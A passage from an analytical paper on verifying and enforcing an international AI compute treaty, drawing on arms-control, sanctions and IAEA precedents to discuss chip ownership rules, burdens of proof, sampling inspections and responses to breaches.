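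Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If an AI treaty copied that definition, a company that split its chips on a ministry's orders could argue that the offence did not apply to it.

### Tanks in the naval infantry

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted weapons by type and location, but its parties still disagreed about who held them. Twenty-two states from NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each group could keep 20,000 tanks.

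The treaty's main aggregation rule, in its third article, counted every weapon of the five types in the area unless it met one of seven exceptions, according to *Article III*, part of an American analysis of the treaty. These included museum pieces, weapons awaiting export and weapons used only for research. An exemption also had to fit the state's normal practice. If a state had kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then claimed 500, the others could object. A state that reported unusually many exempt weapons in more than two consecutive annual exchanges had to explain why if asked.

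When the states exchanged figures at the signing, the Soviet Union left more than 6,000 weapons out of the total counted towards its limits. They belonged to its naval infantry, coastal defence forces, Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence units, internal security bodies and DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. Moscow argued that the counting rule didn't apply to such organisations. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, a history of how the states carried out the treaty, puts the number at 6,289 and says the weapons had been transferred to these units. The Soviet Union had also moved more than 50,000 weapons beyond the Urals in the months before the signing. This was lawful because there was no treaty yet, but it made the other governments more suspicious.

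The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading. In the American view, the article covered every weapon of the listed types, whichever organisation held it, so a state that wanted to leave some out had to prove that an exception applied. One of the listed exceptions supports this view. It exempts certain vehicles held by internal security bodies, but not their tanks or artillery, and would have been of little use if weapons outside the regular forces were already exempt.

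Many governments, including the American one, stopped work on ratification. In February 1991 Moscow conceded that DOSAAF's weapons and the internal security bodies' tanks and artillery counted. That left almost 5,500 weapons in dispute. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, the American account of the settlement, describes several months of talks between Washington and Moscow. The negotiators concluded that only a practical solution that let each side keep its interpretation would work.

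In its *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), delivered in Vienna on 14 June, the Soviet government accepted binding obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty". The other 21 states accepted the statement the same day. The Soviet naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their 3,738 weapons (933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery) but could not acquire more. Moscow had to remove the same number from its other forces in the area, so that its total, including these units, would stay within the treaty's limits. The units also became subject to challenge inspections.

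Moscow had to destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that this meant 466.5 tanks, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up, saying it would be absurd to destroy half a tank. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits, under the exception for internal security, but could have no other weapons of the listed types.

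Under the statement, all land-based weapons in the treaty's categories would from then on count "irrespective of assignment", unless a text expressly exempted them. The American analysis described this as in many ways the most important provision. Moscow had accepted nearly everything that followed from the American reading without accepting the reading itself. The drafters wrote of weapons "in the Treaty-limited categories" so that Moscow would not have to admit that the treaty limited them.

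The treaty took effect in July 1992. Moscow had also pledged in June 1991 to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, though the other states had no right to inspect the work. Russia inherited this pledge and made little progress. Six weeks before the deadline it announced that it could not afford the work, and the others eventually accepted a new deadline of 2000.

An AI treaty could borrow the phrase "irrespective of assignment" almost unchanged, so that chips in a country would count whether they belonged to the army, the police or a university. The test of normal practice would also be useful. If a country's hospitals had 200 exempt H100s before the treaty and 5,000 two years later, the other parties could demand an explanation. But in 1991 the other states could withhold ratification until Moscow gave way, which parties to a treaty already in force could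 not do. The states in 1991 also knew about the disputed weapons from figures Moscow had supplied, whereas a state with 600 undeclared sites would supply no figures for them.

### Counting by ownership

Counting chips by location misses those a state owns abroad. American sanctions law offers a simple way to count by owner instead. Under the Treasury's 50 percent rule, sanctions on a person or company extend to any company in which sanctioned parties together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. Two sanctioned shareholders with 25 per cent each are enough. The rule also applies through a chain of ownership. If a sanctioned businessman owns half of company A, which owns half of company B, both companies are covered, although his economic share in B is only a quarter.

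An AI treaty could add up a government's holdings in the same way. A firm in which a national investment fund owned 20 per cent, a province 20 per cent and an army pension fund 15 per cent would be 55 per cent state-owned, and its chips would count as the state's. Nobody would need to find an order from a minister. But as with any threshold, a government could stay just below it, keeping 49 per cent of the firm, choosing the directors and leaving the other shares to friendly investors. The Treasury's rule covers ownership and not control, so it would not automatically cover a firm that a sanctioned owner held in this way.

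The Commerce Department adopted a version of the rule for export controls in 2025. Its Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The list had not covered a listed company's subsidiaries unless they were listed themselves, so a listed company could buy through a new subsidiary. The affiliates rule, in effect from 29 September that year, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. If an exporter knew that a customer had a listed owner but didn't know the size of the stake, it had to find out or apply for a licence.

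China objected strongly, and after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, the department suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule has been back in force since 10 November 2026 unless the department extended the suspension. The episode suggests that governments can write a workable ownership test quickly, but can also trade it away within six weeks. A test written into a treaty would be harder to drop because the other parties would have to agree.

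### Four difficult owners

The table compares three approaches. The first uses attribution under the general law. The second counts chips as the state's if the state owns at least half of the company that owns them. The third makes each party answer for everything in its jurisdiction.

| Who has the chips | Attribution | 50 per cent ownership | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry's own laboratory | The state's conduct | Counted | Counted |
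| A private firm with a military contract | The state's conduct only if the ministry directed the splitting | Not counted | Counted |
| A state-owned company's foreign subsidiary | The state's conduct only if the state used the subsidiary to split the chips | Counted | Counted in the host country |
| A foreign provider that rents capacity to a state laboratory | The laboratory's training is the state's conduct; the provider's own conduct is not | Not counted | Counted in the host country |

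The ministry's laboratory is the easy case, but even a government laboratory may be run by a private company under contract, as the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos is. Under a jurisdiction rule, nobody would have to decide whether that company was an organ of the state, a delegate or a contractor. Nor would anyone have to decide this for a private firm with a military contract, where the attribution tests are weakest.

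Chips held by a foreign subsidiary are harder to assign. The host country is responsible for them if it has joined the treaty, but otherwise they may not count as any party's. The MIRI draft would make it difficult to send new chips to a country outside the treaty, but the subsidiary might already have some. MIRI notes that parties don't have to enforce the ban on such countries, only to assist, or not impede, reasonable measures against them. The draft also refers to a party's "jurisdiction" without defining the word. Adding "or control", and defining control to include ownership of 50 per cent or more, would make the parent company's government responsible for the subsidiary.

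A developer that rents chips can be in a different country from the chips. A state laboratory that exceeded the limit on rented chips would be conducting the run itself, so its government would break Article IV wherever the chips were. A private firm that rented chips abroad would still be an entity within its home state's jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about customers from non-party states renting chips in party states, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, and they mention banning such rentals as a further option. But inspectors would monitor only declared facilities, and a provider with 15 H100s would not have to declare them.

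The hypothetical state could take advantage of this by renting its 600 clusters of 15 H100-equivalents evenly across 40 countries. Each country would have 15 clusters, totaling 225 H100-equivalents. If every country had a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, and few other undeclared chips, none would exceed its cap, although the state would have 9,000 in total. Once the state used the clusters together for training, they would form a single covered cluster under the MIRI draft's definition, and 40 governments would each have part of it on their territory, probably without knowing.

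To prevent this, a treaty would need a second total for each party, covering the chips it owns, rents or directs anywhere in the world. Some chips would be counted twice, once for the country they are in and once for the state using them, but this is harmless if each total has its own cap. The state would presumably rent through companies that hid its identity, so somebody would have to trace the rentals back to it. It could keep records secret and silence the people who knew at home, but hundreds of providers abroad would hold the rental contracts and payment records, and 40 other governments could demand to see them.

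## What inspectors must prove, and who bears the burden

Rental contracts and payment records are useful to inspectors only if they help prove a breach of the treaty. Suppose inspectors enter one of the 600 sites and count 15 H100s. Under a threshold of 16 per site, they have confirmed that the site is lawful. Under a state-wide cap of 1,000, they have found 15 chips that count towards a breach. Under a rule about purpose, they still have to learn why the chips are there.

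The burden of proof determines who must establish such facts, and the standard of proof determines how convincingly. Both matter a great deal when the suspect is a government, because it controls most of the evidence. The ICJ faced this problem in its first case between two states.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

*The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, is still the usual starting point for arguments about proof against a state that controls the place where something happened. The case arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, in a channel that the British navy had swept and thought safe. Forty-five sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers went back without Albania's consent and cut loose 22 moored mines.

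Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered no evidence, and Albania had only a few launches and motor boats. Britain then argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A naval officer named Kovacic testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav vessels a few days before the explosions. The court sent experts to the port to check his account. It decided that even if the account was true, it did not prove where the mines had gone, and that such a serious charge against a state required more certainty.

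Britain won on the smaller charge that Albania must have known about the mines. The court would not infer this merely from Albania's control of its own waters. Such control doesn't shift the burden of proof, though a state can't answer a request for an explanation simply by pleading ignorance. But control also keeps the victim from getting direct evidence, so the court let Britain rely more freely on inferences from circumstantial evidence, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt.

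The circumstances suggested that Albania had known about the mines before the explosions. It had been watching the channel closely enough to fire on British cruisers that May. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about the British ships but not the mines, and opened no investigation. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts thought the minelayers must have been in the area for at least two hours. The experts also sent a blacked-out boat past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, and observers on shore clearly saw and heard it. By 11 votes to 5, the judges held Albania responsible for the explosions because it had known of the danger and warned nobody.

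*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, concluded that the looser rule on evidence had in practice shifted the burden of proof. That seems about half right. Once Britain had shown that the lookouts could hardly have missed the minelayers, Albania needed a good answer and had none. But Albania's silence did not help Britain prove the charge of connivance.

The case is useful for a treaty on AI chips mainly because it shows the value of a lesser charge. Britain could not prove who laid the mines, but it won by proving that Albania must have known about them. The looser rule on evidence would help less with the 600 sites. The court used it to infer what Albania knew about mines that everyone agreed existed. A government with undeclared sites would deny that there were any, and if the treaty made it responsible for every chip in its jurisdiction, its knowledge would hardly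 matter.

Two other parts of the judgment bear on inspections. The court held unanimously that the British minesweeping in November had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on the mines the sweep had found. A state that secretly enters a foreign warehouse might likewise break the law and still obtain usable evidence. The court also asked Britain for the orders it had given its ships. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal.

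### When the agency cannot verify

The nuclear inspection system deals with missing evidence differently, by changing what has to be proved. The IAEA must verify that a state's declarations are correct and complete, as UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring the declared material. Completeness is much harder to test, because it means that the state has left nothing out.

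Paragraph 19 of the agency's model agreement (INFCIRC/153) allows for this. The agency's board may act if it concludes from the director general's reports that inspectors can't confirm that the state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. It can then report the state to the agency's members and to the UN Security Council. Before acting, it must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* describes this as one of two routes to a finding against a state. The other is Article XII.C of the agency's statute, under which inspectors report a state's non-compliance and the board decides whether it occurred.

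"The state diverted plutonium" and "the agency can't verify that the state did not divert plutonium" are very different claims. The second could be true of an innocent state that has lost its records. To establish it, the agency only needs to show what it doesn't know and why, which removes much of the advantage a state gets from controlling the evidence.

Read literally, the second claim might be true of almost any country, since no agency can search every building. The word "may" lets the board ignore gaps that don't worry it. In the two cases described here, the board acted after inspectors found specific discrepancies and the state failed to clear them up.

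### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of its nuclear material. The list included some plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the same plant. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one operation should match each other and the reactor's history. By July it was clear that they did not match, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The waste indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium that wasn't on the list, though the IAEA could not tell whether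 the amount was grams or kilograms.

Waste stored elsewhere might have settled the question. In September, North Korea let officials briefly visit two places the agency suspected were connected with waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building under military control, but the agency later received information that it also had an underground level. By the winter, the agency wanted samples from that building and from another suspected waste site nearby.

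North Korea refused. It said the sites were military, not nuclear, and objected that the agency was using information from a third party, the United States, which had supplied satellite images. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt if inspectors had reason to think them relevant. It added that its doubts came from its own samples and North Korea's own statements, so it couldn't ignore what it had learned about the sites. This mattered because a case built only on American images would have required the other members to trust one of North Korea's enemies.

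In February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, which gives access to places outside the routine schedule. North Korea refused that too, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance for denying inspectors the information and access that its agreement required. It also found, under the clause in that agreement matching paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The board did not find that North Korea had diverted any plutonium.

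The board made the same pair of findings against Iran in June 2025. It recorded them in a resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which concerns undeclared material and activities at three places. Iran had not credibly accounted for the material, so the agency could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or still had it. The accounts were also still missing some uranium from metal experiments at the Tehran laboratory where Iran had kept its unreported imports. Paragraph 19 lets an agency state its doubts with legal effect, but it doesn't resolve them.

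Computer chips carry no isotopic trace of how they were used, so a chip that performed a banned training run last month looks the same as one that did not. Inspectors would have to look for discrepancies in records instead. For example, a government's register might list 4,000 chips at a facility when the manufacturer's invoices show 5,000.

### What the MIRI draft asks for

The MIRI draft has two standards of evidence and defines neither. Under Article X, a challenge inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". If the treaty's Executive Council approves, the government must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles as they leave. Under Article XII, parties may use force as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is conducting or about to conduct activities aimed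 at developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty.

The draft uses the same adjective to describe the proof needed for inspecting a warehouse and for bombing one, although "evidence" sounds a little more demanding than "information". The court in the Corfu case asked for more certainty for graver charges, and drafters could write that into the text. A tip from one employee might justify an inspection, while an attack would need several independent sources and, unless there was no time, the state's prior refusal of an inspection.

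The wording of the underlying rule also affects what counts as credible information. Suppose an intelligence agency photographs 15 H100s in a warehouse. The draft lets small clusters stay outside declared facilities, so the photograph doesn't obviously show a dangerous activity, and the government could say there was nothing to inspect. Under a state-wide cap, a few dozen such photographs would be good evidence that the country was close to its limit.

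The draft helps the accuser in one respect, by removing the need to prove what the developer intended, a requirement that caused much trouble in the American structuring cases. Under Article II(2)(a), AI development that breaks the limits on training without authorisation from the treaty's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft has no procedure for rebutting this assumption.

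The treaty's presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits is trying to build superintelligence may be too broad. A run needs approval at 10^22 operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in 7.3 days. A university that let such a run continue for eight days without permission would have used about 1.1 × 10^22 operations. If "limits" includes this lower threshold, the presumption would apply to the university.

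The assumption is too narrow for the 600 sites. It applies only once somebody has shown that a run broke the limits in Article IV, and it doesn't cover Article V, which contains the rules on clusters and dispersal. Inspectors who found hundreds of idle clusters couldn't use it to prove what the clusters were for, although Article XII makes their purpose a condition for using force.

Elsewhere the draft puts the burden on the government, mostly for chips that inspectors already know about:

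- A developer that won't show its data and code to the technical body can lose permission for a training run.
- Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body has arranged to certify their destruction, so a state can't explain away 9,000 missing chips by saying that they wore out.
- If the technical body can't get enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, somebody must switch them off, and inspectors must check that they stay off.

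The last of these closely resembles paragraph 19, with a much quicker remedy. But that remedy is almost useless against undeclared sites, because nobody can switch off a chip without knowing where it is.

The draft has weaker tools for undeclared sites. A party with a concern can demand an explanation, which the other government must provide within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the party can ask the Executive Council for help and can request a challenge inspection. But the council can order remedies, such as extra monitoring or giving up chips, only after it determines that there was a violation. Parties also promise not to use deliberate concealment that impedes satellites and other remote monitoring, so concealment is another fact inspectors might be able to prove. For example, a false roof built by a government over the cooling equipment of a supposed grain store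 could be a breach whatever was underneath it.

### Whether refusal should count as guilt

A treaty could go further and presume that a government which refuses to cooperate is cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions this possibility in a footnote, citing nuclear non-proliferation. It also mentions the milder option of treating the refusal itself as a breach of procedure, which the IAEA's board did with North Korea in 1993.

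The case for a presumption starts from the ICJ's observation that the state holds the evidence. The government has the building's keys, its electricity bills and the names of the staff, and it can usually clear up a false suspicion quickly by letting inspectors in. The accuser can do almost nothing without its help. If refusing has milder consequences than getting caught, a guilty government will also refuse, and the right to inspect will be of little use. In the dispute over Soviet tanks, the United States likewise held that a state claiming an exception had to prove that it applied.

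One objection is that presumptions invite false accusations. A rival could invent a report about a cluster in an aircraft factory to get its own people inside, or to have a refusal treated as guilt. Requiring the accuser to name a specific building and give specific reasons would help. The draft also limits harassment by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory, but neither measure would stop a single well-chosen false accusation.

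Governments also have secrets unrelated to AI. An innocent state might refuse to open a bunker where its codebreakers work, much as Britain refused to hand over its naval orders. The IAEA told North Korea that it would discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as it could still take samples. Inspectors of AI chips could be similarly flexible. They mainly need to count chips and see how they are connected, which doesn't require reading anything stored on them. Under the draft, both the inspected government and the one that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the treaty. But some governments would consider even the bunker's location too sensitive to confirm.

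One objection to placing the burden of proof on the inspected state is that nobody can prove a negative. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and give them up. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock that summer and kept poor records. Inspectors could later show that Iraq had once possessed material it could not account for. The American and British governments treated this gap as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003, but the search that followed found no stockpiles.

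The usual reply is that a presumption should be one the state can disprove. No government can show that there are no hidden chips anywhere in the country, but it can show that a particular warehouse holds only grain. However, fifteen H100s fit into two servers, which fit into a van, so finding no chips there proves little unless somebody was watching the doors.

On balance, the milder rule seems better. A refusal can itself be a breach, and it can support a finding that inspectors cannot verify the state's compliance. But a refusal alone shouldn't support a finding that the state trained a forbidden model. Iraq's missing records justified suspicion and further inspections, but they did not show that the weapons existed.

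### What twenty inspections can show

Even with full cooperation, inspectors could not visit every suspicious building. If each site holds 15 chips, 20 inspections a year can uncover at most 300 H100-equivalents. Showing by direct count that a state had exceeded a cap of 1,000 would take 67 successful visits, and so more than three years. Inspectors can reach a conclusion much sooner from a sample.

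Suppose that a country has 6,000 buildings with enough power and cooling for a small cluster, and that 600 of them, or one in ten, contain an undeclared cluster of 15 H100-equivalents. Inspectors choose 20 buildings at random. Each choice has a 0.9 chance of missing, so the chance of finding at least one cluster is

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

An 88 per cent chance sounds encouraging, but one cluster would not prove much. Suppose that the inspectors find two. They have then found clusters in 10 per cent of their sample. With a sample this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share in the whole country runs from about 1.2 to 31.7 per cent. The low end is the cautious figure. It implies about 74 sites:

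0.0124 × 6,000 ≈ 74 sites
74 × 15 ≈ 1,100 H100-equivalents

The state has therefore probably exceeded a cap of 1,000 chips, although inspectors have seen only 30 and neither site reached the threshold of 16. If the state had only 66 such sites, just within the cap, inspectors would find two or more in 20 visits only about 2 per cent of the time.

Whether 2 per cent is small enough depends on the standard of proof. The table shows the fewest undeclared H100-equivalents consistent with each result, using a 95 per cent and a stricter 99 per cent interval. It also shows how often inspectors would do at least that well if there were 600 sites.

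| Clusters found in 20 visits | Chance of finding at least this many | Fewest H100-equivalents (95 per cent) | Fewest H100-equivalents (99 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 per cent | 110 | 20 |
| 2 | 61 per cent | 1,100 | 480 |
| 3 | 32 per cent | 2,900 | 1,600 |

Under the looser standard, inspectors would need to find two clusters to show a breach of the cap, and they would have a 61 per cent chance of doing so in a year. Under the stricter one they would need three, and the chance drops to about a third. Under a threshold of 16 per site, finding such clusters would not show a breach, however many they found. The method also catches only large violations. A state with 100 sites would have 1,500 H100-equivalents, 50 per cent more than the cap allows, but inspectors would have only about a 4 per cent chance of finding two or more of its clusters.

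The calculation generously assumes that the list of 6,000 buildings includes every hiding place, that inspectors recognise every cluster they walk past, that all the clusters are the same size, and that the state leaves its chips where they are despite having a day's warning at each site. Some of the clusters may belong to honest small owners, but this doesn't matter because their chips also count toward the cap.

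Real inspections would not be random either. The draft requires credible information before each one, so inspectors would go where they expected to find something. Two successes in 20 inspections would then be weak evidence about the other 5,980 buildings. In its April post on distributed training, MIRI mentions random inspections as one way to catch an evader, but Article X doesn't clearly allow them. This kind of reasoning would work only if the treaty reserved some inspections for buildings chosen at random.

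Refusals cause even more trouble. Suppose the government opens 18 of the 20 buildings, all of them empty, and keeps the other two closed for reasons of national security. If the closed buildings count as empty, inspectors have found nothing. If they count as clusters, the result is the same as finding two, and the state has exceeded the cap. A government that knew refusals counted as empty would refuse whenever a building with a hidden cluster was drawn. But counting every refusal as a cluster would condemn a state that was only hiding two missile depots. A treaty could instead let inspectors replace a refused building with another chosen by lot, treat each refusal as a breach of procedure, and limit refusals to one or two a year.

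### Evidence that the host does not control

Some evidence doesn't depend on the government granting access, and several recent studies consider which kinds would still be available if it were determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use attached devices that tap the network or measure power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Monitoring devices are of little use at a site nobody has found. Baker and colleagues also expect that all the technical layers could be circumvented until engineers have done much more work on them, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

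Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found much the same mismatch. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to come into wide enough use. He argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because no one can make hardware tamper-proof. A broken seal is useful to an inspector because anyone can check it without knowing what the owner did afterwards.

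Power and heat are easier to measure from outside, and infrared sensors can find large data centres. But 15 H100s draw only a little over ten kilowatts, which a small workshop might also use. Ansari notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training by its power use. If a country had a million buildings of the right size and a sensor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have 20 visits a year to check about 10,000 false leads and at most 600 real ones.

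Opinions differ more about whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective even against a well-resourced state that is cheating. MIRI argues that secretly training a leading model would take tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and that no government could be sure all of them were loyal. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because whether whistleblowing works depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

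Loyalty can make a large difference. If the 600 sites needed 1,200 technicians, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk is

1 − 0.999^1200 = 0.70

If each had a one in 10,000 chance, the result would be only 11 per cent. The huge staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed silent for a long time, which suggests that the smaller figure can be realistic in a closed state. The technicians at the 600 sites might also know little. Someone who looked after two servers in a hospital basement could report 15 chips but might never have heard of the other 599 sites.

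Interviews have the same weakness. Baker and colleagues say their value depends on how well the accomplices lie. Intelligence agencies can work without the host's permission, but their findings are hard for other countries to check, which was part of North Korea's complaint in 1993. An inspection can sometimes turn a doubtful report into firmer evidence. MIRI suggests that equipment at one site might contain traces of connections to other sites, though it concedes that an evader could disguise the traffic.

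Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and most of them are outside any given suspect country, so many of the sales records are too. If training methods let many small data centres act as one, as Kryś and colleagues also expect, looking for large buildings will become less useful, but spreading chips across sites won't change the number delivered to the country. Scher and Thiergart would first count existing chips, then track new ones from the factory onwards.

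Inspectors could then draw up a balance, as they do with nuclear material. Suppose that manufacturers' records show 60,000 H100-equivalents delivered to a country. Its register lists 50,000 in declared facilities, it has certificates for 500 destroyed chips, and surveys suggest that small owners have another 500:

60,000 − 50,000 − 500 − 500 = 9,000

The missing 9,000 chips would be strong evidence that the state had exceeded a cap of 1,000, even if nobody had found a site. Under a threshold of 16 per site, the same balance would not show a breach, because it doesn't reveal where the chips are.

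The balance depends on accurate records. Middlemen may have bought chips under false names before the treaty took effect, and a country that makes its own chips also controls the factory's books. The chips might also have left the country. If smugglers had taken 8,500 abroad, the state would be within its cap but have no documents to prove it, much as Iraq had none for the weapons it had destroyed. A treaty could presume that delivered chips are still in the country until the government shows otherwise, and most governments could meet that burden by keeping good export records. If chips disappeared before anyone had to keep such records, it would be safer for inspectors to find that they can't verify where the chips went than to find that the state is hiding them.

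## What follows a finding when there is no prosecutor

Suppose inspectors report that 9,000 H100-equivalents are missing from a country's records and its government can't say where they went. Domestic investigators would hand such a case to a prosecutor, but treaty inspectors hand it to other governments, which must decide whether the state has broken the rule and then whether to do anything about it.

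### Who votes on a violation

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council makes the first of these decisions. Scher and colleagues require consensus for a challenge inspection and for all the council's "proactive" decisions, which presumably include a finding that a party broke the treaty. Nothing in the text stops a member from voting on its own case. If the 600 sites were in the United States, China would need American consent both to inspect any of them and to have the council record a violation. Either government could protect its friends in the same way. Without a finding, the council can't order a remedy, and the draft gives no court a role.

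Both countries would probably join only if the council decided by consensus, since neither is likely to accept a body that can outvote it. The draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered, so China would know whatever the inspectors knew about the sites, even if the council could never say so. MIRI suggests the council could serve as a neutral arbitrator, but it is hard to see how it could be neutral when one of its two members is the accused.

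By contrast, Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) lets any party request an inspection anywhere in another party's territory. Preparations begin as soon as the director general has checked that the request is in order. The convention's council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarter majority of all its members to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

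That council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on it, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them abstain or support it. Even a country with many allies would struggle to gather 31 votes overnight.

The verdict is harder to get. After the inspection, the council reviews the report and decides whether the state broke the convention. Both states may take part in the review. Under the convention's general rules, a substantive decision needs two thirds of all members, or 28 votes. A reluctant majority can still avoid a finding, but the accused state has only one of the 41 votes and cannot veto the decision.

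Nobody had used this procedure by April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, who asked why Washington hadn't requested an inspection first if it had such specific intelligence about the sites. Washington may have thought it already knew the answer, or it may not have wanted to reveal its sources. In either case, making a procedure easy to use doesn't help if the accuser prefers to act without it.

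Under the chemical rule, a council of two could not block an inspection. If the United States asked to inspect a warehouse in China, neither state could vote. Each could then inspect the other up to the draft's limit of 20 times a year. Adopting the rule would alarm both governments, but it might be the most valuable change to the draft. The same exclusion would not work for verdicts, because nobody would be left to reach one. A technical body could fill part of the gap by certifying a number, for instance that a state has at least 1,100 H100-equivalents outside declared sites when the cap is 1,000, but it could hardly certify why the state put them there.

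### Acting alone

Article XII of the draft lets a party use force on "credible evidence" without the council. The "Protective Actions" it allows include sabotaging computers by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must explain them in public and stop once the threat has gone. Except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

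Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves whatever the treaty said, and that spelling out the consequences deters cheating and makes abuse less likely. But the safeguards are weak in the most dangerous cases. Suppose China sabotages 40 sites in the United States. Under the draft, parties are not to retaliate against a measured action that meets the treaty's conditions, but the United States would reply that this one did not meet them. The council is supposed to review the action afterwards, but it needs consensus to find fault. China could block a ruling against itself and the United States could refuse to approve what China did, leaving two nuclear powers in a dispute over an attack with nobody to settle it.

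The exception for emergencies could also cover nearly every case. The hypothetical state needs between a day and a month to complete a banned training run, while sanctions take months or years to have an effect. A party that discovered the run in progress could always say it had no time for milder measures.

Force works badly against dispersed chips. Destroying 40 of the 600 sites would leave 560, with a total of 8,400 H100-equivalents. If some of the sites were in hospital basements, an air strike to destroy two servers would kill people. The draft also can't make an attack lawful by authorising it, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. The Charter's article on self-defence refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how far a state may act before one happens, and training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense.

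### Lawful responses short of force

A government that can't get a verdict from the council may still judge for itself whether another state has broken the treaty, and respond under general international law. If it judges wrongly, its own response may be unlawful.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a "material breach" as repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A small violation of a central rule can therefore qualify. When a treaty has many parties, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or end it. A party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everybody's position, as secret rearmament would under most disarmament treaties. A state must normally announce what it intends to do and wait three months, except in cases of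 special urgency. Drafters could specify that exceeding a state-wide cap by more than a stated margin is a material breach.

Suspension, however, is an awkward response to secret AI training because it frees the injured state to train large models itself. Governments that joined because they feared superintelligence would be allowing a second dangerous project in response to the first.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state commits to make the violator comply. The injured state might freeze the violator's assets or withhold goods it owes the violator under a trade agreement. The Articles on State Responsibility require countermeasures to be proportionate and, where possible, reversible, and they rule out force. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, and must end the countermeasures once it does. The term "sanctions" also covers unfriendly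 but lawful acts, such as refusing visas. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but China and the United States can each veto them.

Withdrawal would suit an injured party even less. Under Article XV of the draft, a state may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must first give up its large chip clusters or have them disabled. An honest state that left because a rival was cheating would lose its declared chips while the rival kept its hidden ones.

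### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought treaty negotiators worried too much about catching violators and too little about what came next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961).

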